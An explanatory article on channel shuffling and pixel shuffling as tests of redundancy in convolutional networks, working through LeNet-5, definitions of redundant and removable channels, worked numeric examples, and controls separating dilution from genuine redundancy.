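# Channel and pixel shuffling as tests of redundancy in convolutional networks

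## Channels, feature maps and redundancy in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that computes its answer in a series of layers. Each layer turns one stack of number grids into another, and each grid in a stack is a channel. In channel shuffling and pixel shuffling, an experimenter scrambles one part of what the network computes and measures how much the output changes. For example, the experimenter might replace a channel's values for each image with its values for another image. When the output barely changes, researchers often conclude that the scrambled part was redundant. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what a channel contributes to the next layer.

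### How a layer combines its channels

A colour photograph has three channels, one each for red, green and blue. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the channel axis as a set of different views of the same data, like the left and right tracks of a stereo recording. Deeper in a network, each channel, also called a feature map, holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. Programs process images in batches, so the data passed between layers is a four-dimensional array, or tensor, of size images × channels × height × width.

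A filter contains one small grid of weights, say 5×5, for each input channel. To compute an output value, the layer lays the grid over a patch of the input channel, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the 25 products. Then it slides the grid along and repeats. It does this for every input channel, adds the results position by position, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols:

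$$A_{i,n}^{k} = f\Big(b_i^{k} + \sum_{j=1}^{C_{i-1}} H_i^{k,j} \star A_{i-1,n}^{j}\Big)$$

Here $A_{i,n}^{k}$ is channel $k$ of layer $i$ for image $n$, $C_{i-1}$ is the number of incoming channels, $H_i^{k,j}$ is the grid of weights leading from input channel $j$ to output channel $k$, $b_i^{k}$ is the bias and $f$ is the nonlinearity. The star is the sliding multiplication, which at row $r$ and column $c$ gives

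$$(H \star A)(r,c) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} H(p,q)\,A(r+p,\,c+q).$$

The letters follow Sathish and Sheet (2019), who applied both kinds of shuffling to a small digit-reading network in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*. The sum over input channels follows the documentation for *Conv2d* in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The star denotes a cross-correlation, since a true convolution would flip the grid first, but Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when the network learns the grid.

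The values $A$ are activations, which the network computes for each image. The values $H$ and $b$ are parameters, which the network learns during training and then uses unchanged for every image. A shuffling test changes the activations but not the parameters.

Because the contributions add, input channel $j$ can reach output channel $k$ only through its own term in the sum. Suppose an experimenter replaces $A_{i-1,n}^{j}$ with a disturbed version $\tilde A_{i-1,n}^{j}$. The total inside $f$ then changes by exactly

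$$H_i^{k,j} \star \big(\tilde A_{i-1,n}^{j} - A_{i-1,n}^{j}\big)$$

and every other channel's term stays as it was. That change can be small because the disturbed channel happens to resemble the original, or because the weights on it are small. It can also disappear inside $f$: a ReLU turns −2 and −5 into the same zero. So even in a single layer, a small effect has several possible causes.

### One digit through LeNet-5

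LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described LeNet-5, a network for handwritten digits that is still a standard first example. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a simplified modern version with these sizes for a single image:

| Step | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input digit | 1 × 28 × 28 | none |
| First convolution, 5×5 filters | 6 × 28 × 28 | 156 |
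| 2×2 average pooling | 6 × 14 × 14 | none |
| Second convolution, 5×5 filters | 16 × 10 × 10 | 2,416 |
| 2×2 average pooling | 16 × 5 × 5 | none |
| Fully connected layer | 120 | 48,120 |
| Fully connected layer | 84 | 10,164 |
| Fully connected layer | 10 | 850 |

If the input is a greyscale picture of a seven, 28 pixels on each side, the first layer adds a border two pixels wide, which makes it 32×32. A 5×5 filter fits into this square at 28 positions across and 28 down. (In general, an input of width $w$ with a border of $p$ pixels, a filter of width $m$ and a step of $s$ gives $\lfloor (w+2p-m)/s \rfloor + 1$ outputs across.) Six filters produce six channels, so 156 parameters generate 4,704 activations. When Dive into Deep Learning trained the network on small pictures of clothing, some of the six channels reproduced the garment's silhouette and the rest responded to its edges. Which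 channels reproduced the silhouette and which responded to edges varied from one training run to the next.

Pooling then shrinks each channel separately. For a block holding 0, 1, 3 and 8, average pooling keeps the mean, 3, and max pooling keeps the largest value, 8. LeCun used pooling to blur the exact position of a feature, because only its rough position relative to other features helps to identify a digit.

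The second convolution mixes channels. Each of its 16 output channels is a sum of six filter responses, one for each first-layer channel, passed through the nonlinearity. After another round of pooling, the network flattens the remaining 400 values into a vector and feeds it to three fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. The last layer produces ten scores, one per digit, and the network predicts the digit with the highest score.

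The 1998 network had sparser wiring at that second convolution. Each of the 16 channels took input from three, four or all six of the first-layer channels, and each first-layer channel fed only ten of the 16. The more important reason LeCun gave was that different inputs would force the channels to extract different, and hopefully complementary, features. So the worry that channels might duplicate one another dates back to LeNet-5. The wiring also affects a shuffling test, because disturbing one first-layer channel of the original network can change only ten of the 16 channels in the next layer, whereas in the textbook version it can change all 16.

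LeNet-5 attaches a separate weight to each of its final 400 values, so a value's position in the 5×5 grid matters. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean. The network's last layer had one channel per class, and the means served directly as class scores. Later designs usually put a single linear layer after the averaging. In both designs, the class scores depend on each channel's average response, not on where in the channel the responses occurred.

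Researchers evaluate a network by training it on one set of images and testing it on images it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly. LeCun trained LeNet-5 on 60,000 digits from the MNIST collection and tested it on 10,000 others. Its accuracy was 99.65% on the training digits and 99.05% on the test digits.

Test accuracy is a common but coarse measure in shuffling experiments. It changes only when predictions go from right to wrong or back, however much the ten class scores shift. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) note in *Frivolous Units* that two networks can be equally accurate without computing the same function. They therefore counted the test images whose predicted label stayed the same, whether or not the label was correct.

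### Reasons to suspect redundancy

The textbook LeNet has 61,706 parameters, slightly more than the number of training images in MNIST, which is a modest excess by later standards. Casper and colleagues say that networks usually have several orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples. Such networks mostly still do well on new data, though one would expect a model with that much freedom to memorise its training set and do badly on anything else. In 1998 LeCun called it "somewhat of a mystery" that fully connected networks with so many free parameters had fairly low test errors. He conjectured that training by gradient descent begins with small weights, which keep the network close to a much simpler one, and adds effective capacity only gradually.

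Extra parameters often improve accuracy only slightly. LeNet-4, a predecessor of LeNet-5 with about 17,000 parameters, had a test error of 1.1%. LeNet-5 has about three and a half times as many parameters and reached 0.95%, an improvement not much larger than the uncertainty of about 0.1 points that LeCun attached to such figures. Casper and colleagues found that, for several architectures, test accuracy does not fall when the network is made wider by adding channels to its layers. If additional channels neither help much nor hurt, many of them may duplicate others or contribute nothing.

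This is only a guess, and the parameter count supports it less than it seems to. In the textbook LeNet, the two convolutional layers hold 4% of the parameters, while the first fully connected layer holds 78%. Any surplus in LeNet-5 is therefore mostly outside the filters that produce its channels. The result on width concerns channels, but it describes whole networks and doesn't identify any individual channel that could be removed. Identifying one requires defining "redundant" and testing channels one at a time.

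### Redundant, removable and unused channels

"Redundancy" can refer to several properties that are easily confused. A channel is *redundant* if its activations can be reconstructed, exactly or nearly, from the other channels in its layer. A channel is *removable* if deleting it, without changing anything else in the network, leaves the output nearly the same. A channel is *unused* if the next layer gives it zero weight, so it cannot affect the output.

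Casper and colleagues, whose word for removable is "prunable", proved by construction that a network can have either redundancy or removability without the other. Three channels are enough to see it. Let the next layer compute, at each position,

$$y = 5A^1 - 4A^2 + 0\cdot A^3,$$

and let $A^2$ always equal $A^1$, while $A^3$ varies independently of both. Since the first two channels are copies, $y$ is simply equal to $A^1$. If $A^1$ is 2, then $y = 10 - 8 = 2$.

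Channel 3 is unused, so it can be removed, but it isn't redundant, because its values can't be worked out from channels 1 and 2. Channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1 and so is fully redundant, yet deleting it alone changes $y$ from 2 to 10. Removing it without changing the output requires also changing the weight on channel 1 from 5 to 1. Channel 1 is redundant for the same reason, but only one of the two can be removed.

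A channel can also be removable without being strictly unused. If the weight on $A^3$ were 0.01, or if $A^3$ were zero for nearly every image, deleting it would hardly matter. The weights of 5 and −4 are contrived, and the construction proves only that such a network is possible. But when Casper and colleagues counted removable and redundant units in trained image classifiers, the two counts followed clearly different trends in some of them, so the distinction is useful in practice.

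Two standard procedures correspond to these definitions. In *ablation*, an experimenter removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measures the effect. For a single channel, this is close to a direct test of removability. *Pruning* permanently deletes components to make a network smaller or reduce the computation it needs. In structured pruning, the components are whole channels or filters, and engineers usually train the network further afterwards so that the remaining weights can compensate. Deleting one of the six first-layer channels from the textbook LeNet removes the 26 parameters that produce the channel and the 16 grids of 25 weights that connect it to the second layer, for a total of 426 parameters. In the three-channel example, ablation makes channel 2 look indispensable, but a pruning method that readjusts the remaining weights can delete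 it without loss.

### The reasoning of a shuffling test

A shuffling test leaves the component in place and gives it the wrong content. The argument has three steps:

1. Disturb: permute one part of the activations, or of the input image, at random, and leave the rest alone.
2. Measure: compare the network before and after, by its test accuracy or by how similar the activations of a later layer remain.
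3. Infer: conclude from the size of the change how much the network needed that part.

Sathish and Sheet tested for redundancy in a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. They shuffled one first-layer channel at a time across images and, in a separate experiment, shuffled the pixels within a channel. In both experiments, they measured the second layer's activations and the network's accuracy. They inferred that a channel is redundant if shuffling it does not significantly change the second layer's activations.

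Disturbing a channel and measuring the effect raises few objections, apart from the choice of measure. The disputed step is inferring redundancy from the result. Shuffling channel 3 of the example across images leaves $y$ unchanged, so one would infer that the channel is redundant, although it is not redundant by the definition above. For channel 3 this is only a difference in wording, since the channel can be removed anyway. For channel 2 the inference leads to the wrong decision. Shuffling that channel changes $y$ by four times the difference between two images' values, so anyone who trusted the test would keep the channel, even though the network could do without it after a single weight is corrected.

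## What each kind of shuffle destroys and preserves

The shuffle that led to the wrong conclusion about channel 2 replaced each image's values with another image's. An experimenter can also scramble the positions inside a channel, or connect intact channels to the wrong weights. A channel can look essential under one of these shuffles and dispensable under another.

### Five ways to shuffle a layer

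Let $A_n^k(p)$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $p$ for image $n$, in the layer the experimenter shuffles. For one image, these values form a grid with one row per channel and one column per position.

- *Across-sample channel shuffle*: choose a channel $k$, draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the images in the batch, and set $\tilde A_n^k = A_{\pi(n)}^k$. Row $k$ now comes from another image, while the other rows stay. Sathish and Sheet call this "channel shuffling".
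- *Pixel shuffle*: draw a random permutation $\sigma_k$ of the positions and set $\tilde A_n^k(p) = A_n^k(\sigma_k(p))$, which reorders the entries of row $k$. Sathish and Sheet did this to one channel at a time. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, did it to every channel of a layer, with a separate permutation for each.
- *Column shuffle*: draw one permutation $\sigma$ and use it for all the channels of an image, so that whole columns of the grid move. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, drew a different permutation for each image.
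- *Within-patch shuffle*: cut each channel into blocks and permute the values inside each block, independently of the other blocks and channels. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *PatchShuffle Regularization*, introduced it as a training aid, not a test: they scrambled a small share of the training images or feature maps to reduce overfitting.
- *Channel-order shuffle*: draw a permutation $\tau$ of the channels and set $\tilde A_n^k = A_n^{\tau(k)}$, which reorders the rows. Fan and colleagues call this "channel-wise shuffle", a name easily mistaken for Sathish and Sheet's "channel shuffling".

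The across-sample shuffle applies the method of permutation importance to a hidden channel. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one of a model's inputs across samples raises the model's error.

A block of $m \times m$ distinct values has $(m^2)!$ possible orders, which is 24 for a 2×2 block and 362,880 for a 3×3 block. Kang and colleagues give this count, but their matrix formula permutes only whole rows and whole columns, so it can produce only 4 of the 24 orders of a 2×2 block. Their description in words is the better guide for reimplementing the method.

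| Shuffle | Channel's values over the dataset | Channel's mean and histogram for each image | Layout within the channel | Alignment between channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across-sample channel | kept | replaced by another image's | intact, but from another image | broken between the shuffled channel and the rest |
| Pixel | kept | kept | broken | broken |
| Column | kept | kept | broken | kept |
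| Within-patch | kept | kept, even for each block | broken inside blocks only | off by less than a block |
| Channel-order | kept, but fed to other weights | kept, but fed to other weights | kept | kept |

Alignment here means that values at the same position in two channels describe the same place in the image. The pixel, column and within-patch shuffles change only where a channel responds, not how strongly it responds on average, so they can't test whether the network needs that average. The other two shuffles change the average that reaches each weight. The across-sample shuffle uses only values that the channel produced for real images, but it may combine them with the other channels' values in a way that no image would.

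### One example by hand

Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2×2 map. Channel 1 responds to vertical strokes and channel 2 to horizontal ones. The next layer detects corners. At each position, it adds the value of channel 1 to twice the value of channel 2, subtracts 8 and applies a ReLU. The image's score is the sum of the ReLU outputs over the four positions.

In image 1, only the top-right position responds strongly enough, with 3 + 2×5 − 8 = 5. In image 2, only the bottom-left does, with 4 + 2×3 − 8 = 2. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each map from the bottom row.

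| Shuffle | Image 1, channel 1 | Image 1, channel 2 | Image 2, channel 1 | Image 2, channel 2 | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 3 / 0 4 | 2 5 / 0 0 | 1 0 / 4 0 | 0 0 / 3 1 | 5 and 2 |
| Across-sample, channel 1 | 1 0 / 4 0 | 2 5 / 0 0 | 0 3 / 0 4 | 0 0 / 3 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Pixel, channel 1: top and bottom trade places | 0 4 / 0 3 | 2 5 / 0 0 | 4 0 / 1 0 | 0 0 / 3 1 | 6 and 0 |
| Column: the same exchange in both channels | 0 4 / 0 3 | 0 0 / 2 5 | 4 0 / 1 0 | 3 1 / 0 0 | 5 and 2 |
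| Within-patch, channel 1: each row is a block, and the top one changes | 3 0 / 0 4 | 2 5 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 4 0 | 0 0 / 3 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Channel-order | 2 5 / 0 0 | 0 3 / 0 4 | 0 0 / 3 1 | 1 0 / 4 0 | 3 and 3 |

The pixel shuffle raises the score of image 1 from 5 to 6 because it happens to move a larger value to the corner. Shuffling can therefore strengthen a response as well as weaken it, so signed changes may cancel when averaged over many images.

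The column shuffle doesn't change either score because this filter covers a single position and the score doesn't depend on where the corner lies. A 3×3 filter would combine each value with new neighbours, which would generally change the scores. The within-patch shuffle harms only image 1, whose corner lies in the disturbed row. After the channel-order shuffle, the two images have the same score, though every map is intact.

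### When a shuffle changes nothing

The numbering of channels is arbitrary. Let the vector $h$ hold all the channel values at one position, and let the next layer compute $Wh$. If an engineer reorders the channels with a permutation matrix $P$ and reorders the columns of $W$ to match, the result is

$$(WP^{\top})(Ph) = Wh,$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give the version for convolutions, in which the same reordering applies to the weights at every offset of the filter. In the textbook LeNet, the six channels of the first layer have 720 possible orders and the 16 of the second about 2×10¹³. So some 1.5×10¹⁶ differently ordered networks compute exactly the same function. (Each second-layer channel supplies 25 inputs to the first fully connected layer, so those weights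 move in blocks of 25.)

Other parts of a network have to follow the new channel order too. Batch normalization rescales each channel with its own stored statistics, so those statistics must be in the same order, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out. A residual network adds a block's input to its output through a shortcut, so the channels at both ends of the block must share one order.

Positions within a map have no such symmetry. A convolution uses the same filter at every position. According to *Interfaces and Modules*, permuting the weights inside that filter produces a different convolution, not a relabelled version of the old one.

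A channel-order *test* leaves out the matching step. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, state exactly when this makes no difference. They write a network as $f(x) = W\varphi(g(x)) + b$, where $g$ stands for the earlier layers and $\varphi$ for the nonlinearity. The unmatched permutation gives $WP\varphi(g(x)) + b$, and subtracting one from the other shows that the output stays the same exactly when

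$$W(P-I)\,\varphi(g(x)) = 0.$$

If $P$ only swaps units $i$ and $j$, with activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ and outgoing weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, the left side becomes $(w_i - w_j)(h_j - h_i)$. So the swap is harmless for an image only if the two units have the same outgoing weights or the same activation on that image. Duplicate units meet the second condition, and so do two dead units, which output zero for every image. Swapping a dead unit with a live one usually changes the output.

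In the earlier three-channel example, channels 1 and 2 are exact copies, so swapping them doesn't change $y$, but shuffling or deleting channel 2 alone does. A harmless swap is therefore evidence that two channels are interchangeable, but not that either can be removed.

How often a permutation leaves every prediction unchanged varies between networks. Kumar and Najan tried 64 random permutations that moved every hidden unit on each of 24 tiny networks with eight hidden units, and every permutation changed at least one prediction on the 16 scoring inputs. In eight of 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the chosen permutation of the final layer's inputs changed no prediction on 10,000 test images, though the class scores may still have changed.

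Comparing units' incoming weights does not reliably find such pairs either. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) picked two units from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The units' outputs were proportional, with a cosine similarity of 1, but the similarity between their incoming weights was −0.02.

Pixel shuffling has an exact blind spot of its own. Take a convolution with no nonlinearity after it, let its filter wrap around from one edge of the map to the opposite edge, and follow it with global average pooling. With $M$ positions, the average of output channel $k$ is

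$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p}\Big(b^k + \sum_{j}\sum_{q} H^{k,j}(q)\,A^j(p+q)\Big).$$

Fix one filter offset $q$. As $p$ runs over all positions, $p+q$ also visits every position exactly once, thanks to the wrap-around. The sum of $A^j(p+q)$ over $p$ is therefore $M$ times the channel's mean $\bar A^j$, and the whole expression reduces to

$$b^k + \sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{q} H^{k,j}(q)\Big)\bar A^j.$$

Only the channel means remain, and a pixel shuffle preserves them, so every channel in such a network passes the pixel-shuffling test, including any the network needs. The same is true of a shuffle placed directly before global average pooling, whatever the earlier layers compute.

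Real networks usually break one of the assumptions. If the map is padded with zeros instead of wrapping around, a 3×3 filter applies all nine weights to a value in the interior, but only six to a value on an edge and four to one in a corner, so moving a value changes its influence. A nonlinearity before the averaging also makes the output depend on position. With its ReLU, the corner detector's score for image 1 went from 5 to 6, but without the ReLU the score would be 7 + 2×7 − 4×8 = −11 before and after any pixel shuffle. The textbook LeNet flattens its last maps instead of averaging them.

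### Layers that share the names

Two standard building blocks have almost the same names as these tests. The *channel shuffle* of *ShuffleNet* (2017), a network design for mobile devices, works together with group convolution, which saves computation by dividing the channels into groups and connecting each filter to just one group. If two such layers were stacked directly, no information would pass between groups, so a channel shuffle between the layers distributes each group's channels across all the groups. *Multi-Person Pose Estimation with Enhanced Channel-wise and Spatial Information* (2019) describes the shuffle as arranging the channel numbers in a grid with one row per group, transposing the grid and flattening it. Nine channels in three groups, 012 | 345 | 678, become 036 | 147 | 258.

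This order is the same for every image and is set from the start of training, so the weights in later layers adapt to it. *Dynamic Shuffle* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with an order that a small auxiliary network chooses for each image, again to improve accuracy. Neither version tests how a trained network performs when its channels are in the wrong places.

The *pixel shuffle* layer enlarges images by interleaving the values of $r^2$ channels of size $H \times W$ into one channel of size $rH \times rW$. *CEN-HDR* (2023) illustrates this with four 4×4 channels that become one 8×8 channel, in which the four values from each position form a 2×2 block. *Efficient Video Super-Resolution through Recurrent Latent Space Propagation* (2019) notes that the operation is reversible and keeps nearby values together. A random pixel shuffle is also reversible if one records the permutation,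 but it scatters neighbouring values.

### Choices in running the test

Most experimenters shuffle the input of a convolution, after the previous layer's nonlinearity and pooling. An across-sample shuffle has the same effect before or after pooling, because pooling treats each channel of each image separately. For shuffles of position, the placement can matter. If an experimenter permutes the values within 2×2 blocks just before a 2×2 pooling step that uses the same blocks, the pooled output stays the same, since neither the mean nor the maximum of four values depends on their order.

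Fan and colleagues trained residual networks with shuffling, and they also shuffled the values on the shortcuts so that the network could not learn to ignore the convolution and rely on an undisturbed copy. For 32×32 images, the standard design would have produced final feature maps of 1×1, which leaves nothing to permute, so they removed some of the early downsampling to obtain 4×4 maps.

Fan and colleagues drew new permutations at every pass. This matters most when a network trains on shuffled data, because a fixed channel order would only relabel the channels, and the next layer's weights could learn to match it. New permutations also make the output vary from run to run, so one has to average several passes.

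They used the same permutation for all the images in a batch, after finding that separate ones made no difference. Sharing a permutation is not always safe, though. Agrawal and colleagues used shuffled activations as input to a linear classifier. If all their images had shared one permutation, a classifier trained on those activations could have compensated for the shuffle by learning the same weights in a different order.

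A random permutation of a batch leaves one image, on average, with its own values, whatever the batch size. With the 10,000 MNIST test digits in batches of 256, that is about 40 digits, too few to matter much. But with two images, as in the worked example, a random permutation changes nothing half the time. Giving each image the values of the next one in the batch, and the last image those of the first, avoids this.

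Repeated values have a similar effect on pixel shuffles. Agrawal and colleagues found that only about 28% of the activations in the fifth convolutional layer of their network were non-zero. At that rate, a pixel shuffle replaces a zero with another zero at about half the positions.

Swaps between images of the same class leak more information. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the images receive values from their own class, and a seven with another seven's channel may still be recognisable as a seven in the next layer. If such swaps did no harm, a measured drop of 9 points in accuracy would correspond to a drop of 10 points among the images that received another class's values. With a hundred equally common classes, this correction shrinks to about 1%. It becomes much larger if the images arrive sorted by class, because a whole batch may then contain only sevens, and a channel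 that the network relies on to recognise them could appear redundant.

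## The LeNet-5 experiment with channel and pixel shuffling

Sathish and Sheet first named channel shuffling and pixel shuffling as a pair of tests in a four-page paper, published in June 2019 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They argued that engineers size networks by rule of thumb and so end up with more parameters than the task needs. They suspected that some of the excess was spread across several layers, where existing methods would miss it because they checked one layer at a time.

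### The two networks

Sathish and Sheet compared LeNet-5 with LeNet-5x10, a version with ten times as many parameters in each layer. They trained both on MNIST to convergence and then ran the test digits through them in batches of 256, shuffling one first-layer channel at a time.

They do not give the number of channels in the wider network, but one can infer it for the first layer. Every first-layer filter has the same number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters means 60 filters instead of six.

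The number of channels in the wider network's second layer is less clear. With 60 incoming channels, each second-layer filter has 60 × 25 + 1 = 1,501 parameters, so 16 filters would have about ten times the 2,416 parameters in LeNet-5's second layer. But Sathish and Sheet label their plots with channels 83 and 92 of the wider network, and with channel 10 of LeNet-5, whose first layer has only six channels. The labels therefore probably refer to second-layer channels, and the wider network probably has 160 of those. Its second layer would then have about 100 times as many parameters as LeNet-5's, not ten. In either case, the first layer, where the shuffling took place, has 60 channels.

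### Cosine similarity as a score

To measure the effect, Sathish and Sheet compared each second-layer channel $A_2^k$ with the version $\tilde A_2^k$ that the network computed after the shuffle. Their score was the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{CS}(A_2^k,\tilde A_2^k)=\frac{A_2^k\cdot\tilde A_2^k}{\lVert A_2^k\rVert_2\,\lVert\tilde A_2^k\rVert_2}$$

The formula treats each channel as a list of numbers. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Proportional lists score 1, and lists with no position where both are non-zero score 0.

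The division makes the score independent of the response's strength. In the worked example, the across-sample shuffle cut the corner detector's only non-zero output for image 1 from 5 to 2, yet the cosine similarity is exactly 1. For image 2, the shuffle removed the response, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

Cosine similarity also depends on the average activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of scoring descriptions of what a neuron responds to, shows this by adding 1 to every activation in a network that classifies birds. The cosine-based score fell sharply, even though the next layer's biases could have absorbed the added constant. The other scores did not change. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the mean from each list of values.

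The cosine similarity between unrelated channels depends on the network's nonlinearity. The textbook version of LeNet-5 in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a sigmoid, whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. If those outputs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, two unrelated channels have a cosine similarity of about 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. For a ReLU applied to normally distributed inputs centred on zero, the similarity is only about 0.32. Sathish and Sheet don't specify which nonlinearity they used, so it is unclear how low a score would have to be to count as a large change.

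### The wider network changed less

In LeNet-5x10, the cosine similarity stayed high for several of the shuffled channels under both kinds of shuffle, while in LeNet-5 it dropped for some channels. The wider LeNet-5x10 also lost much less accuracy than LeNet-5, whichever channel was shuffled.

Sathish and Sheet concluded that LeNet-5x10 is the more robust network and that the filters whose channels made the least difference to accuracy add redundancy. They give the results only as plots. The labels on the four accuracy plots cover only two combinations, channel shuffling in LeNet-5 and pixel shuffling in LeNet-5x10, each of which appears twice. Readers therefore have to rely on the paper's description for the overall pattern.

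### Dilution

The wider network would probably have changed less even without duplicate channels, because each second-layer value is a sum over all the first-layer channels, and one term out of 60 usually matters less than one out of six. Sathish and Sheet did not calculate the size of this dilution effect, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

Let $S = T_1 + \dots + T_C$ be a second-layer value before the bias and the nonlinearity, where $T_j$ is the contribution of first-layer channel $j$. Suppose the contributions are independent and have mean zero and the same variance $v$. The other channels then carry no information about a shuffled channel, so there is no redundancy.

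An across-sample shuffle of channel 1 replaces $T_1$ with $T_1'$, a contribution of the same typical size from an unrelated image. The other $C-1$ terms appear in both the old sum $S$ and the new sum $\tilde S$, and only they contribute to the average product:

$$\mathbb{E}[S\tilde S]=(C-1)v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2]=\mathbb{E}[\tilde S^2]=Cv.$$

Over many values, the cosine similarity is therefore about

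$$\frac{(C-1)v}{Cv}=\frac{C-1}{C},$$

which is 0.83 for six channels and 0.98 for 60. A pixel shuffle gives the same figures if the scrambled channel's contribution keeps its typical size and its average of zero.

Real channels contribute unequally. If channel $j$ accounts for a share $s_j$ of the variance, shuffling it gives a similarity of about $1-s_j$. In a six-channel network, some channels therefore score well below 0.83, as some did in LeNet-5. But the shares add up to 1, so the average score over all channels is still $(C-1)/C$. Contributions with a non-zero mean raise the scores further. If the mean equals the standard deviation, the two figures become 0.976 and 0.9997.

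Accuracy drops less with more channels for the same reason. The shuffle changes the sum by $T_1'-T_1$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/C}$ times that of the sum. This ratio is 58% for six channels and 18% for 60, and a smaller change to the sum alters fewer predictions.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) had already described this effect for hardware faults. It considers an output that averages $n$ equal inputs, each of which fails with a small probability $p$. The variance of the resulting error is about $p/n$, so it shrinks as the network grows. If the output instead depends on a single input, the variance stays at about $p$ however many inputs there are, so extra width helps only if the network spreads its computation across the added neurons.

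### Separating dilution from redundancy

The same model extends to layers that contain copies. The table assumes that copies have equal outgoing weights, so they shift the output in the same direction, and that each shuffled channel gets its own permutation.

| First layer | Similarity after shuffling one channel | Similarity after shuffling a sixth of the channels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 unrelated channels | 0.83 | 0.83 |
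| 60 unrelated channels | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 6 copies of one channel | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60 channels: ten copies of each of six | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Shuffling one channel at a time gives six identical channels and 60 unrelated ones the same score. Shuffling the same fraction of each set distinguishes them. If Sathish and Sheet had shuffled ten channels of LeNet-5x10 for every one of LeNet-5, dilution alone would have produced equal scores, and a higher score for the wider network would have needed another explanation. That explanation could be redundancy, but it could also be that the wider network relies heavily on a few channels that the random choice of ten mostly misses.

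When Casper and colleagues compared networks of different widths by ablation, they removed the same proportion of units from each. They note that each unit in an untrained layer of $n$ units accounts on average for $1/n$ of the variance of the output. Removing a given proportion of the units therefore has the same expected effect at any width, and if a trained network departs from this pattern, the difference must have come from training.

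That suggests repeating the shuffling test on LeNet-5x10 before training, as a second control. If shuffling one channel barely changes the second layer in the untrained network either, the high similarity after training isn't evidence that the network learned duplicates. A third option is to measure redundancy directly. Casper and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. They treated the remaining units as redundant.

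These controls all supply a reference value. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows how much such a value can matter in a study of a language model. Varshney estimated the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and found that two estimates from separate samples would agree with a cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Another team had reported 0.996 between such directions in an original model and a compressed one. Varshney argues that nobody can tell whether 0.996 means compression preserved the direction without knowing that team's sample size. He also recommends pairing the cosine with a measure that is sensitive to scale. Such a measure would have detected the corner detector's drop from 5 to 2.

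For LeNet-5, the obvious reference values are 0.83 and 0.98, adjusted for the nonlinearity and for unequal contributions. The results are not tabulated, so readers cannot check whether LeNet-5x10 exceeded its own reference values.

### Searching for duplicates with one bright pixel

Sathish and Sheet acknowledged that shuffling does not explain how the redundancy arises. To investigate this, they used the unit impulse response, a tool from signal processing. They gave the trained network an image that is zero everywhere except at one pixel and recorded each filter's output.

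In the first layer, the result is easy to predict. If the bright pixel is at row $r_0$ and column $c_0$, the sliding multiplication gives

$$(H\star A)(r,c)=H(r_0-r,\;c_0-c),$$

so every filter prints its own 25 weights, rotated by 180 degrees, before the bias and the nonlinearity act on them. Comparing the responses of two first-layer filters therefore amounts to comparing their weights. In the second layer, each response combines the responses of all the first-layer channels.

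Sathish and Sheet compared pairs of responses using normalized cross-correlation. The basic form of this method slides one response over the other, computes the cosine similarity at each offset and keeps the largest value. The six first-layer filters of LeNet-5 give a 6×6 table of similarities. LeNet-5x10 had more pairs of highly correlated responses, which they took as support for the shuffling result.

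A larger number of similar pairs is weak evidence, though. Six filters form 15 pairs and 60 form 1,770, so the wider network would have 118 times as many similar pairs even if the share of similar pairs were the same. Sliding the responses also counts two filters as duplicates when one is a shifted copy of the other, such as two edge detectors that respond one pixel apart. Their channels differ at each position, so merging them would require shifting the next layer's weights as well as adding them.

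Wide convolutional layers do not always contain near-duplicate filters, either. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller directly compared the weights of filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In fully connected networks, wider layers had more duplicates. When they grouped units whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.9, a layer of 100 units formed 91 groups, while a layer of 1,000 formed only 356. In convolutional networks with 100, 500 or 1,000 first-layer filters, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones.

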